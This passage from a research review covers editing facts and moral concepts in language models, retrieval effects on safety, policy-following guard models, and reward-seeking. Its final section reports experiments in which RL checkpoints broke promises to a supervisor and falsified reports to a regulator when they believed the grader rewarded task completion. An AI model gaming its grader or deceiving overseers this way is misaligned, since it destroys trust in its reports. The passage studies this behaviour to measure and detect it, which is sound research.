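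They started with 21,782 edits to facts, such as changing Michael Jordan's sport from basketball to soccer. For each edit, they used Wikidata, a public database of linked facts, to find words connected to the subject, the old answer and the new answer. They took the ten rarest words in each group, because rare words distracted the model more than common ones, and kept the five closest in meaning to the subject or answer. One of the words kept for basketball was FIBA, the sport's international federation. A language model then used each word in a short sentence that could come naturally before the question.

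Park, Choi and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the model gave the new answer and didn't mention the old one within 50 tokens. These are some of their results for 1,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, in percent. General ability is the average score on five standard tests. The unedited model averaged 49.9.

| Method | No earlier text | Word related to the old answer | Old answer itself | General ability |
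|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 90.9 | 72.7 | 46.4 | 47.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 73.7 | 63.7 | 67.0 | 16.6 |
| EMMET | 94.2 | 90.5 | 78.0 | 7.4 |
| CoRE | 92.4 | 83.1 | 55.4 | 47.6 |

MEMIT's score fell by 18 percentage points when a sentence mentioned FIBA or something similar, and by 44 when one mentioned basketball. The larger drop partly reflects a model's tendency to repeat words it has just read, but that can't explain the effect of FIBA, which isn't an answer to the question. Edits made with EMMET, another method, persisted well in every context, but EMMET severely damaged the model.

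Related words lowered the success rate of edits more than other words did, especially when they came from the user. With the earlier sentence in the user's turn, MEMIT succeeded 73.9% of the time. Replacing the related word with a random one raised this to 85.2%, and using an unrelated sentence raised it to 87.4%. The bare word "FIBA" would lower it nearly as much as the full sentence, so the rest of the sentence hardly mattered.

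The activations suggest how this happens. Of all the words in the earlier text, the model attended most to the related word much more often than the 21% expected by chance. In the Tim Cook example, Park, Choi and colleagues also translated the activations at each layer into the word they would produce if the model stopped there. "Apple" gradually emerged in the later layers. MEMIT changes earlier layers, so attention to "iPhone" seems to bring the old answer back in layers after the edited ones. Attention alone is weak evidence of cause, but the experiment with random words supports the same explanation.

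Their remedy, CoRE, is a modified version of MEMIT. MEMIT already calculates each edit with some text in front of the fact, but that text starts with a word like "Therefore" and has little to do with the subject. CoRE uses text containing the subject, the old answer and the new one. It also adds a penalty for letting the model's activations vary with the text in front:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}} = \frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\lVert h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\rVert^2$$

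Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ after the $i$-th piece of text, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the number of values in each activation, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. CoRE roughly halved the drop in success caused by related words, from 18 points to 9. Most of the improvement came from the better choice of text, which alone raised success with related words from 72.7% to 80.1%. After editing with CoRE, the model paid less attention to words related to the old answer and more to words related to the new one.

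Prompts that openly doubt an edit undo it more often than prompts that contain a stray word. *SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) tested 150 edited facts with prompts that questioned the new answer or suggested that the old one was correct. Edits made to Llama 2 7B with ROME survived 1.3% of the time when the prompt questioned the new answer and 23.3% of the time when it suggested the old one. New facts stated in the prompt survived even less often, 0% and 4% of the time.

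SAKE, the method they propose, survived 92.0% and 98.7% of the time. It leaves the weights alone. The developer collects the model's final activations for about 100 rewordings of a fact, with the old answer and with the new one, and calculates a formula that turns the first set into the second:

$$m(h) = Ah + b$$

When a prompt is close enough to the collected examples, SAKE applies $m$ to the last activation before the model answers. The change comes after the model has processed the user's objection, which may explain much of why the edit survives when a user expresses doubt. The edit would presumably survive a good objection too. SAKE also has to detect every prompt to which the edit applies, which is already hard for a fact. On questions that required a second step, such as naming the son of a newly edited president, SAKE was right only 44.3% of the time on Llama 2, compared with 27.5%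 for ROME.

### Knowledge that depends on its original context

A revision can also fail when the context lacks text that was present in training. In *Uncovering Context Reliance in Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion weights on passages that each contained several facts, then asked about each fact separately. The later a fact came in the passage, the worse the models recalled it. One measure of overlap between the models' answers and the correct ones was up to 56% lower for facts after the sixth than for the first.

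The models had learned the later facts but couldn't retrieve them without the text that had come before them. When Zhou and colleagues put that text before the question, making sure it didn't contain the answer, the probability of the right answer almost recovered.

They also proved that a single training step can produce this effect in a simplified model. The idea is easiest to see with two words, one relevant to the fact and one that happened to be nearby. Represent them by $p$ and $q$, two vectors of length 1 at right angles. If the model pays equal attention to both, it works from their average, $h = (p+q)/2$. Suppose the training step adds $\eta h$ to the weights for the new answer, where $\eta$ is the size of the step, and that the old answer was already linked to $p$ with strength $a$. The scores are then:

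| Words present | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $q$ | $\eta/2$ | $a/2$ |
| $p$ alone | $\eta/2$ | $a$ |

If $\eta$ is between $a$ and $2a$, the model gives the new answer when both words are present and the old answer when $q$ is missing. The training step was large enough to outweigh the old association when it was weakened, but not at full strength.

Two remedies failed. Splitting the passage into separate sentences slightly improved recall of the later facts but reduced recall of the early ones, probably because words like "he" no longer referred to anything. Training on paraphrases lowered recall throughout. This fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that a model trained on paraphrases could repeat a fact but not reason with it. SDF may avoid much of the problem because its documents introduce the fact in thousands of different ways, so recall doesn't come to depend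 on any one of them.

Zhou and colleagues' own remedy, COIN, trains the model to make similar predictions from the whole passage and from only its last few words. It adds this term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x_{1},\dots,x_t)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid x_{t-k+1},\dots,x_t)\big)$$

where $T$ is the length of the passage in tokens, $k$ is the number of recent tokens, and KL measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. The fall in recall between the first fact and the later ones shrank from 41.8% to 22.9%.

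### From facts to moral concepts

CoRE and COIN both make a model's answer depend less on the text before it. That is right for a question about Tim Cook's employer, which doesn't change with the conversation. But "This car has never crashed" is a lie when the seller says it to a buyer and not when he says it on stage while playing a crook, and only the earlier text distinguishes the two cases. A developer who used these methods on "dishonest" would have to separate context that should change the answer from context that shouldn't. A user's claim that nobody can lie by telling the truth shouldn't change the answer, so it would make good training text for CoRE, unlike the stage directions.

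A concept also has more links that could bring back an old association. Many conversations never mention FIBA, but it is hard to discuss a dishonest car sale without words like "true", "lie" and "fact", which have strong ties to the old definition. Nobody has tested whether related words affect concepts as they affect facts. If they do, the most natural conversations about the seller would also be the most distracting.

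Plausibility may matter for moral revisions too. A company might train its model to treat every surprise party as a serious deception. That revision would be less plausible than the wider notion of dishonesty, and so closer to the false law of gravity. The model might apply the rule when planning a party but reject it when asked to critique it.

Argument is the hardest of these tests to apply to a revised concept. An astronomer can refute the inverse-cube law by observing an orbit, but no observation settles what "dishonest" should cover. The Kansas model conceded many of Claude's points and called the matter complex, but it still maintained that the amendment had passed, so its belief was clear. If the seller argued for four turns and the model ended by calling his remark "nuanced", we couldn't tell whether the new definition had survived.

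## What happens to a revised concept when documents are retrieved?

A retrieval system can put a concept's old definition in the prompt even when no user is arguing for it and no one intends to challenge the model. The system splits a collection of documents into passages, scores each by how well it matches the request, and gives the model the best few. Some systems score passages by the words they share with the request, and others compare numerical representations of meaning.

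Suppose the man selling the crashed car asks an assistant to improve his advertisement, and the assistant searches for guidance. The search might return pages about photographs and prices but miss the company policy that defines dishonesty. It might return a blog post arguing that a true statement can't be dishonest. Or it might return a news story that calls a dealer dishonest for winding back an odometer, which fits both definitions but uses the word in its old sense. A missing definition is mainly a problem when the developer keeps the definition in a document, since a fine-tuned model has it in its weights, but text that contradicts the definition can affect the model in either case.

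### Missing definitions

Contracts often give ordinary words special meanings and define them once, many pages from the clauses that use them. Wu and Xiao studied what happens when a model reads the later clause without the definition. One distribution agreement in their tests defines "Trademarks" as the names listed in its Exhibit A, and another clause requires the distributor to tell the manufacturer about unauthorised use of the Trademarks. Most readers who saw only that clause would think the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't in Exhibit A, but under the definition the duty covers only the listed names. GPT-5.6 Terra got this wrong when it had only the clause, but answered correctly once it was given the definition.

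The clause doesn't indicate that the word has a narrow meaning, because its author wrote for people who had the whole contract. A model that depends on retrieval often has only parts of it. In Wu and Xiao's experiments on commercial contracts, the system retrieved eight passages at a time, and these included the relevant definition in only 29% to 44% of cases.

To find out which words cause the most trouble, they created vocabularies for a fictional trading desk and restaurant group, then tested models on multiple-choice questions without the definitions. These are the error rates, in percent:

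| Kind of word | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Common word with a new meaning | 44.2 | 36.5 |
| Invented word | 25.3 | 12.7 |
| Common word with its usual meaning | 14.8 | 4.2 |

The models had more trouble with a familiar word given a new meaning than with a word they had never seen, presumably because they reverted to the familiar meaning. GPT-6 Astra follows a redefinition almost perfectly when the prompt states it, so its errors here come from not having the definition.

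The models' answers gave little sign that a definition was missing. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong on its first attempt. When Wu and Xiao asked each of those questions ten more times, it repeated the same wrong answer every time on 93 of them, and a majority vote was still wrong on 142. They also measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer looked more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, where 50% is chance. For redefined common words, the figure was 56% when they measured doubt by disagreement between the ten answers and 46% when they used the model's stated confidence. A developer therefore can't rely on a model's apparent uncertainty to decide when it should look up a definition.

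Supplying the original definition raised DeepSeek's accuracy on the invented vocabularies from 69.9% to 96.6%. Asking the model to write its own definition first barely helped, as it corrected 86 answers but made 79 correct ones wrong. Some of the gain from the original definition may come from shared wording, since an option that repeats words from the definition is easier to pick. But on the 180 questions where a check found no such clue, accuracy still rose from 61.7% to 91.1%.

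Definitions helped less with real contracts. GPT-5.6 Terra got 320 of 1,500 contract questions wrong without the definition. Adding the definition fixed 163 of these errors but introduced 83 new ones, so accuracy rose only from 78.7% to 84.0%. Some definitions point to other parts of the contract, and in one case the answer depended on a redacted exhibit. Some of the questions were also faulty. A model had drafted the questions and answers, and when two other models checked 20 contract questions, both supported the recorded answer on only 13. How much a definition helps also depends on how the questions are written. On a separate set of 671 contract questions, built differently, the original wording raised accuracy from 77.2% to 98.2%.

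Making a model rely more heavily on the retrieved text doesn't solve the problem. When Wu and Xiao used contrastive decoding to strengthen the prompt's influence on each word the model writes, accuracy on contract questions fell from 74.7% to 71.9%. Adding the definition of every defined term the system detected worked better, raising accuracy from 82.1% to 88.2%. But this works only when the term appears, and the car seller may never mention honesty when asking for a livelier advertisement. A developer with one important definition would do better to put it in every prompt or train it into the weights.

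### Documents that contradict the revision

A retrieved document can weaken a trained revision that it contradicts. In one test, Slocum and colleagues asked a model about an implanted false fact and started its response for it with a call to a web search tool, which returned a detailed account of the truth. Belief in the false fact fell substantially, even though models trained by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) had mostly kept their implanted beliefs when presented with arguments against them.

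They then reversed the test by giving the unedited model search results that supported the false fact. For most kinds of fact, these results moved it towards the falsehood about as much as the true results had moved the SDF model towards the truth. Search results could therefore also overturn beliefs learned in pretraining, so the implanted beliefs were not unusually weak.

The effect was weakest when the account appeared in the system prompt, stronger when a user presented it (especially with confidence and authority), and strongest when it appeared in web search results. This is inconvenient for a developer who hopes to protect a definition by repeating it in the system prompt. But Slocum and colleagues tested each position separately, so they didn't show that a search result would override a system prompt that contradicted it.

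Other studies seem to find the opposite problem, that models keep relying on what they learned earlier. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes a test in which the prompt's premises contradicted stored knowledge. Accuracy fell to nearly 50%, the level of guessing, and fine-tuning helped only slightly. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models are more likely to ignore retrieved text the further it departs from their prior knowledge. The results may differ partly because Slocum and colleagues' search results gave several paragraphs of consistent detail instead of a bare premise.

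A model's tendency to resist documents that differ greatly from its prior knowledge might not protect a revised concept. A page that treats only false statements as dishonest agrees with much of the pretraining data, so it may not differ much from the model's prior knowledge. The document and the prior association would then both weigh against the new definition.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) cites one estimate that retrieval returns contradictory web paragraphs for 57.2% of real questions, and another that the model is right in 47.4% of cases where it and the retrieved text disagree. By the second estimate, a developer who told the model always to prefer its own answer would get wrong answers in about half of those cases, as would one who told it always to follow the retrieved text.

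The difference between definitions and facts could help a revised concept persist when documents are retrieved. If a search returns reliable reports that Kansas voters rejected an amendment, a model should change its answer. A page on which "dishonest" covers only false statements may accurately describe how many people use the word, but it gives the model no reason to abandon the definition its developer chose. In principle, the model could report the page's usage and still apply its own definition. Training documents could show assistants doing this, for example by summarising the blog post for the car seller and then advising him to mention the crash. Whether a model would learn the distinction is an open question.

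### Old usage in passing

Most retrieved pages will use the word without arguing for a definition, as the odometer story does. In Goworek and Dubossarsky's experiment, a sentence that used a redefined word in its old sense weakened the redefinition without reversing it, but the new definition was in the prompt. The nearest evidence for revisions in the weights is the test by Park, Choi and colleagues, in which the question followed a sentence that mentioned something connected to an edited fact's old answer.

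Rare words caused most of the damage. When the sentence contained a common word connected to the old answer, MEMIT's edits persisted 88.0% of the time, nearly as often as with no earlier text. This is mildly reassuring for a revision of "dishonest", because the words that usually surround it, such as "true" and "lie", are common. But those words may be more strongly tied to the concept than a common word is to a basketball player.

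Whether an edit holds up also depends on the editing method. *SUIT* (2025), which introduces another method for editing facts, reports results on the same benchmark. When the context included a sentence related to the old answer, MEMIT succeeded 70.4% of the time, AlphaEdit 87.9% and SUIT 91.2%. But AlphaEdit did badly in Slocum and colleagues' tests of belief, so an edit can withstand a distracting sentence and still fail when a model needs to reason with it.

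### Safety training with documents in the prompt

None of these studies fine-tuned a model on a new moral definition and then gave it retrieved text that used the old one. The closest evidence about a moral concept comes from ordinary safety training, which teaches models to refuse harmful requests. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) tested eleven models on 5,592 harmful questions. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with retrieved documents. Each model answered once without documents, once with five Wikipedia paragraphs and an instruction to use only those, and once with the same paragraphs and permission to also use its own knowledge.

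Eight of the eleven models behaved markedly differently when given documents, mostly for the worse. Letting them use their own knowledge as well made little difference. Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of the questions without documents and 9.2% with them. Its unsafe answers fell into 7 of the 16 risk categories without documents and all 16 with them.

The obvious suspect is dangerous material in the documents, but An and colleagues judged only 5.3% of the sets of paragraphs to be unsafe. These are some of the rates of unsafe answers, in percent, when the model had to answer from the documents:

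| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 |

Models were most likely to answer a question unsafely when the retrieved documents were unsafe, but such documents were so rare that 82% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers came when the documents were safe. In one case, a model turned a passage about police using GPS trackers into advice on using GPS to escape pursuit. Models also added dangerous details from their own knowledge, even when told to use only the documents. Gemma's low rates of unsafe answers are misleading because it was bad at using documents and refused 22% of harmless questions.

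An and colleagues suspect that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful questions asked without documents, but doesn't carry over to summarising sources. If so, retrieval leaves the model's concept of harm intact but gives the model a task in which it doesn't apply that concept. Their experiment can't separate the effect of the documents from the effect of the task, because the prompts with documents also had different instructions.

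Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, varied the documents more carefully. They tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights on 346 harmful questions whose answers appear somewhere in Wikipedia. Each model answered with no documents, with a set that included the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, and with random harmless documents. The table gives the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly:

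| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

Some of the questions concern historical events, so a correct answer isn't always harmful. Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore also had three safety classifiers judge each response, and counted it as unsafe if at least two agreed. By this measure, every model was least safe when the documents included the answer and safest when they were random. With documents on the same topic, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe responses about as often as without documents or less often, Phi-4 slightly more often, and Qwen clearly more often. For example, Qwen refused to explain how to disperse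 a chemical agent when it had no documents. When given documents on the topic, its response said that they lacked the answer and then gave instructions anyway.

Access to the harmful answer, rather than extra text alone, therefore explains most of the decline in these five models, and a related topic adds to the risk in at least one. This also casts some doubt on An and colleagues' figure for safe documents, because some of their "safe" sets may have included the answer the user wanted. They counted a document as unsafe only if two models agreed that it was, and an ordinary encyclopedia article can contain a dangerous answer without looking dangerous.

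The random documents made models safer partly because the models refused questions that the documents didn't cover. When Phi-4 had no documents, it refused a question about causing fatal car accidents because the request was harmful, but when it was given random pages about gardening, it refused because they didn't mention the subject. A developer who only counted refusals would conclude that the model's concept of harm had held up, even though the model hadn't used it in the second case.

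All the models in both studies are small or old by now. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results suggest that better safety training can limit the problem, though even that model became much less safe when the documents were unsafe.

### Judging evidence after many edits

Revising a model may also make it worse at deciding which documents to trust, including on subjects that the revision never touched. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 successive edits to facts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 174 other facts. For each one, Anand gave the model a question $q$ and a passage $c$, and compared the answer that the unedited model remembered, $y_{\text{mem}}$, with a rival answer, $y_{\text{alt}}$:

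$$M(q,c) = \log P(y_{\text{alt}} \mid q,c) - \log P(y_{\text{mem}} \mid q,c)$$

$M$ is positive when the model gives the rival answer a higher probability than the remembered one. For example, if the probabilities are 0.6 for the rival and 0.2 for the remembered answer, $M$ is about 1.1. Some passages supported the remembered answer. Others presented the rival as a genuine update, a plain false claim, or a false claim backed by unsupported authority.

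One set of edits, made using LoRA fine-tuning with cautious settings, left the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, unchanged at 62.75%. But when the passages made plain false claims, $M$ varied 36% less from fact to fact, so the model distinguished less sharply between cases.

A system that answers only when the model strongly prefers one answer works well if strong preferences are usually correct. After editing, the error rate in the quarter of cases with the strongest preferences rose from 21.7% to 34.2%. Anand also averaged the error rate as the system went from answering only its surest cases to answering all of them. The LoRA edits raised this average by 0.107, while random weight changes of the same size raised it by 0.005. MEMIT did about as much harm as LoRA, although it made the model more inclined to follow documents and LoRA made it more inclined to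 follow memory.

For every question, Anand then gave the model retrieved passages that included a correct document, an outdated one and a deliberately misleading one. Accuracy fell from 59.2% before editing to 47.1% after the LoRA edits and 45.4% after MEMIT. Real searches rarely produce so much conflict. On a second model, Mistral 7B, applying the same 1,000 edits in different orders changed the harm more than threefold, so the size of the harm is uncertain.

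Revising one concept may not cause the same harm as making 1,000 unrelated edits. But the LoRA result shows that the problem extends beyond methods that calculate changes to the weights directly, and SDF also uses LoRA, with tens of thousands of documents. If SDF had the same side effect, teaching a model the new definition of dishonesty could also make it worse at telling its developer's policy from a stranger's blog post.

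## Do revised notions of harm and honesty hold in new settings?

Companies that run chatbots often redefine harm, usually without retraining the chatbot. They use a guard model, a second model that judges whether the chatbot's words or actions break a safety policy. Guard models are useful for studying revised notions of harm because they only judge cases. They have no other task that could conflict with applying the policy, so a wrong verdict is a failure to apply it.

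### A fixed list of harms or a supplied policy

Guards such as LlamaGuard learned a fixed list of harms in training, including violence and self-harm, which omits much of what individual businesses worry about. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) give the example of Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. The list can also be too broad, since a medical service may want to block sexual content but still discuss anatomy. Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues (2026), in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools*, add that companies may want rules about discussing competitors, for which there is almost no public training data.

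DynaGuard takes a developer-written policy as input each time it runs. To train it, Hoover and colleagues wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and combined these into 40,000 policies. They generated a conversation for each policy and had GPT-4o check it against one rule at a time, because models check single rules more accurately than long lists. They then trained Qwen3 models on these examples and an equal number from ordinary safety datasets.

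Their test, DynaBench, has 543 conversations governed by rules that don't appear in the training data. They report F1 scores, which combine precision $P$ (the share of flagged conversations that really break the policy) with recall $R$ (the share of violations that the guard flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Model | Average of six ordinary safety tests | DynaBench |
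|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard3 | 72.1 | 13.1 |
| WildGuard | 80.0 | 20.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.9 | 70.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.1 | 73.1 |

LlamaGuard3 did badly even though Hoover and colleagues put the policy in its prompt as an extra category of unsafe content. Training on a list of harms seems to teach a model very little about following a different policy. When Hoover and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model only on ordinary safety data, its score on WildGuard's safety test rose from 41.0 to 79.6, but its DynaBench score rose only from 26.7 to 33.3. Training it only on custom policies raised its DynaBench score to 75.4 and its WildGuard score to 68.0, although those policies contained no list of harms.

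Much of DynaBench has little to do with harm. Its rules cover business matters such as discounts, and some require the guard to count how often a user says a word. Two of its 16 categories come closer to testing a revised concept. In "anti safety" cases, the policy allows something that a guard might normally flag, such as anatomical terms in a clinic. In "ultra safety" cases, the policy forbids language that standard lists treat as safe. These two categories can help show whether a revised concept holds, but the overall score combines them with the other 14.

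Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025), in *Safety Through Reasoning*, used a test with more of this conflict, because its policies can contradict the harms a guard model learned in training, for example by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in legal work. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to give verdicts directly and another to write out its reasoning first. The first had an F1 score of 0.818, no better than the model's 0.822 before this training, while the second scored 0.882. Limiting the reasoning to one sentence lowered the second copy's score to 0.837, although the same limit made no difference on ordinary safety tests.

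Reasoning at length seems to help mainly when the policy differs from what the guard learned. It may let the guard work through the policy's terms before an old association determines its verdict. This is a guess, because Sreedhar and colleagues didn't thoroughly check whether the reasoning they trained on was correct. Training the guard to judge whether conversations stayed on an assigned topic also helped, raising one version's score from 0.862 to 0.909. Whether a remark is off topic depends entirely on the instructions, so this training may have given the guard practice in reading them.

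### The same behaviour under two policies

As with ordinary honesty tests, a guard model can score well overall without using the policy if its learned idea of harm matches the policy in most cases.

Pairs of cases with the same behaviour but different policies can expose a guard that ignores the policy. Suppose an assistant emails a customer's file to an outside accountant. One policy allows it to send files to approved contractors, and the other forbids it to send them to anyone outside the company. A guard that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so it gets exactly one right. If a tester gives credit only when both verdicts are right, that guard scores zero, whatever its notion of harm.

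To write a single diagnostic case, a developer has to know which verdict the old definition implies, and a model's learned idea of harm is hard to pin down. A pair of cases avoids this problem by presenting the same content under two policies that require different verdicts, so one of the correct verdicts must contradict the old idea. For example, a developer could test the wider notion of dishonesty by showing a guard model the seller's "two years without a scratch", once under a policy that forbids only false statements and once under a policy that also forbids misleading ones.

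In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained guards on cases like these. Their dataset, AdaptiveSafety, has 10,939 training examples and 1,000 test examples, most of them records of what an AI agent did. The policies have 1 to 100 rules. Some examples keep the record and change a permission, a threshold or an exception in the policy. Others keep the policy and change the record, for instance by making the agent refuse instead of act. A third group reorders or relabels the rules, which shouldn't affect which ones the agent broke.

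AdaGuard was made by further training Qwen3Guard, a guard model with a fixed list of harms, so comparing them shows what the further training achieved. The table gives accuracy in percent. About half the cases in each test are violations, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Guard | AdaptiveSafety | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 58.9 | 51.9 |
| AdaGuard 8B | 89.5 | 76.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 64.1 | 80.1 |
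| GPT-5.2 | 76.1 | 83.1 |

Qwen3Guard had the policy in its prompt but flagged only 6 of the 267 violations in DynaBench. A model that began with the same weights flagged three quarters of them after training on fewer than 11,000 examples. A model that has learned a list of harms can therefore still learn to apply other policies.

The skill carries over only partly to new material. AdaGuard's accuracy was 13 percentage points lower on DynaBench than on its own test, and DynaGuard's was 16 points lower on AdaptiveSafety than on DynaBench. Some of this drop in accuracy probably comes from the difference between judging conversations and judging records of actions.

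Feng and colleagues report accuracy per example, not per pair. If the whole test consisted of pairs, an accuracy of 89.5% would mean that AdaGuard got both verdicts right in at least 79% of them, since each error can affect only one pair. But the test also contains other kinds of examples, so the share of pairs AdaGuard got right could be much lower.

Even a perfect score on pairs would show only that the guard's verdicts follow the policy while the policy is in the prompt. A guard can apply a rule against sending files outside the company by comparing the record with the rule, without using any concept of harm. A better test of a changed concept would be a policy such as "harm includes leaving a buyer with a false belief", with the guard left to work out which remarks do that.

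### Widening whose harm counts

Another way to revise a model's concept of harm is to change whom it covers. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) tried to train a model to give weight to animal welfare. Midtraining means training on documents after pretraining and before the model learns to act as an assistant. Their main comparison, however, started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which was already an assistant, so it was closer to synthetic document finetuning (SDF).

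Brazilek and Tidmarsh had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite write about 2,500 documents, such as institutional reports, claiming that empathy for other species arises naturally in AI systems trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. The documents presented attention to welfare as part of competent work and never told the reader to care about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained one copy of a language model on these documents and, for comparison, another copy on a similar number of questions about animals with compassionate answers.

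The ANIMA test has 26 questions on subjects such as farming, wildlife management and fictional species. A judge model marks each answer on up to 13 criteria, including whether it considers the animals' interests and whether it mentions large-scale harm to animals when the question doesn't. A model that refuses to discuss the subject scores poorly. The model trained on documents scored 76.8%, and the one trained on questions and answers scored 40.4%.

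Both models correctly answered every question about things that plainly can't suffer, so their concern hadn't spread to everything. In a separate experiment, concern did spread to people. A model trained on the animal documents showed more compassion towards humans than one trained on documents about urban density, even though the animal documents never mentioned humans.

Documents saying that AI assistants care about animals also worked better than documents that only praised attention to welfare. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' worry that a model can learn about a value without adopting it.

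The comparison between documents and questions isn't a fair test of format, because the document model trained on about 5.1 million tokens related to compassion and the question model on about 0.2 million. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also wrote the documents and judged the answers. In another comparison, documents written by Gemini led to a score of 46.7%, against 37.3% for those by Grok 4 Fast and 38.4% for those by Claude Haiku 4.5. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that Gemini may write better training data, but the judge may also have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own writing.

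The advantage didn't last. Brazilek and Tidmarsh went on to train both models on ordinary instructions that had nothing to do with animals:

| Ordinary examples | Trained on documents | Trained on questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

They write in their list of contributions that the gains survive later fine-tuning, but in their abstract that the advantage disappears after 5,000 examples. Each description fits at least one row of the table. In the last row, the model trained on questions and answers oddly gained 10 percentage points from training that didn't involve animals. ANIMA must partly measure how well a model answers questions in general, so the final scores don't show how much of the original change remained.

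This experiment can't distinguish a changed concept from a changed tendency to act on it. The model may have started counting a hen's suffering as harm, or it may have counted it all along and learned to bring it up, which ANIMA rewards. Asking the model directly which farming practices cause harm, before and after training, would help separate these explanations.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

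A model can also behave honestly because it expects a reward for honesty. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior a grader scores highly, so a model may learn to work out what scores well and do that. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. As long as the grader rewards honesty, a reward-seeking model and an honest one behave the same way. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader.

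The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) to teach the model the grader's preferences, because a capable model may recognise a preference stated in the prompt as a test. One set of documents wasn't enough, because a model that learns the grader likes a certain style of code and starts using it may have inferred that users like it too. In an early trial, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from documents that EU law favoured a coding style, and concluded that the leadership must favour it as well.

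Højmark and colleagues therefore wrote documents in which two authorities wanted opposite things, and trained a second copy of the model on documents with the preferences swapped. Let $G$ be the grader, $D$ the other authority, and $f$ a feature such as double quotation marks in code. If $R$ is the share of outputs with that feature, the measure is

$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where $G_f$ means that the grader prefers $f$ and $D_{\neg f}$ means that the other authority prefers the opposite. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The documents describe only what each authority prefers, never how AI models behave, so the model can't produce the result by imitating them.

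To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The measure mostly identified the authority each version was trained to please. However, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The original model had also leaned towards the grader.

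They then tested four checkpoints (saved copies) from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. On coding style, the later checkpoints sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and EU law, the gap changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints weren't just better at absorbing documents.

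For the honesty experiment, the documents described tasks that an agent couldn't complete without secretly breaking a constraint. In one version, the grader rewarded completing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other version reversed these preferences. Højmark and colleagues then gave the models a test called Broken Promises Coding, in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it will never use a certain file-editing tool. It can't finish the task without that tool. These are the shares of runs in which it broke the promise:

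| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Compared with documents saying the grader rewarded honesty, documents saying it rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint broke promises about as often after the completion documents as before them, but almost never after the honesty documents, which accounts for the large difference.

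Broken Promises Coding closely resembles the situations in the documents, so Højmark and colleagues also tested the same models on Log Falsification, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies figures in reports to a regulator. Again, the belief about the grader made little difference at the early checkpoint and a large difference at the late one.

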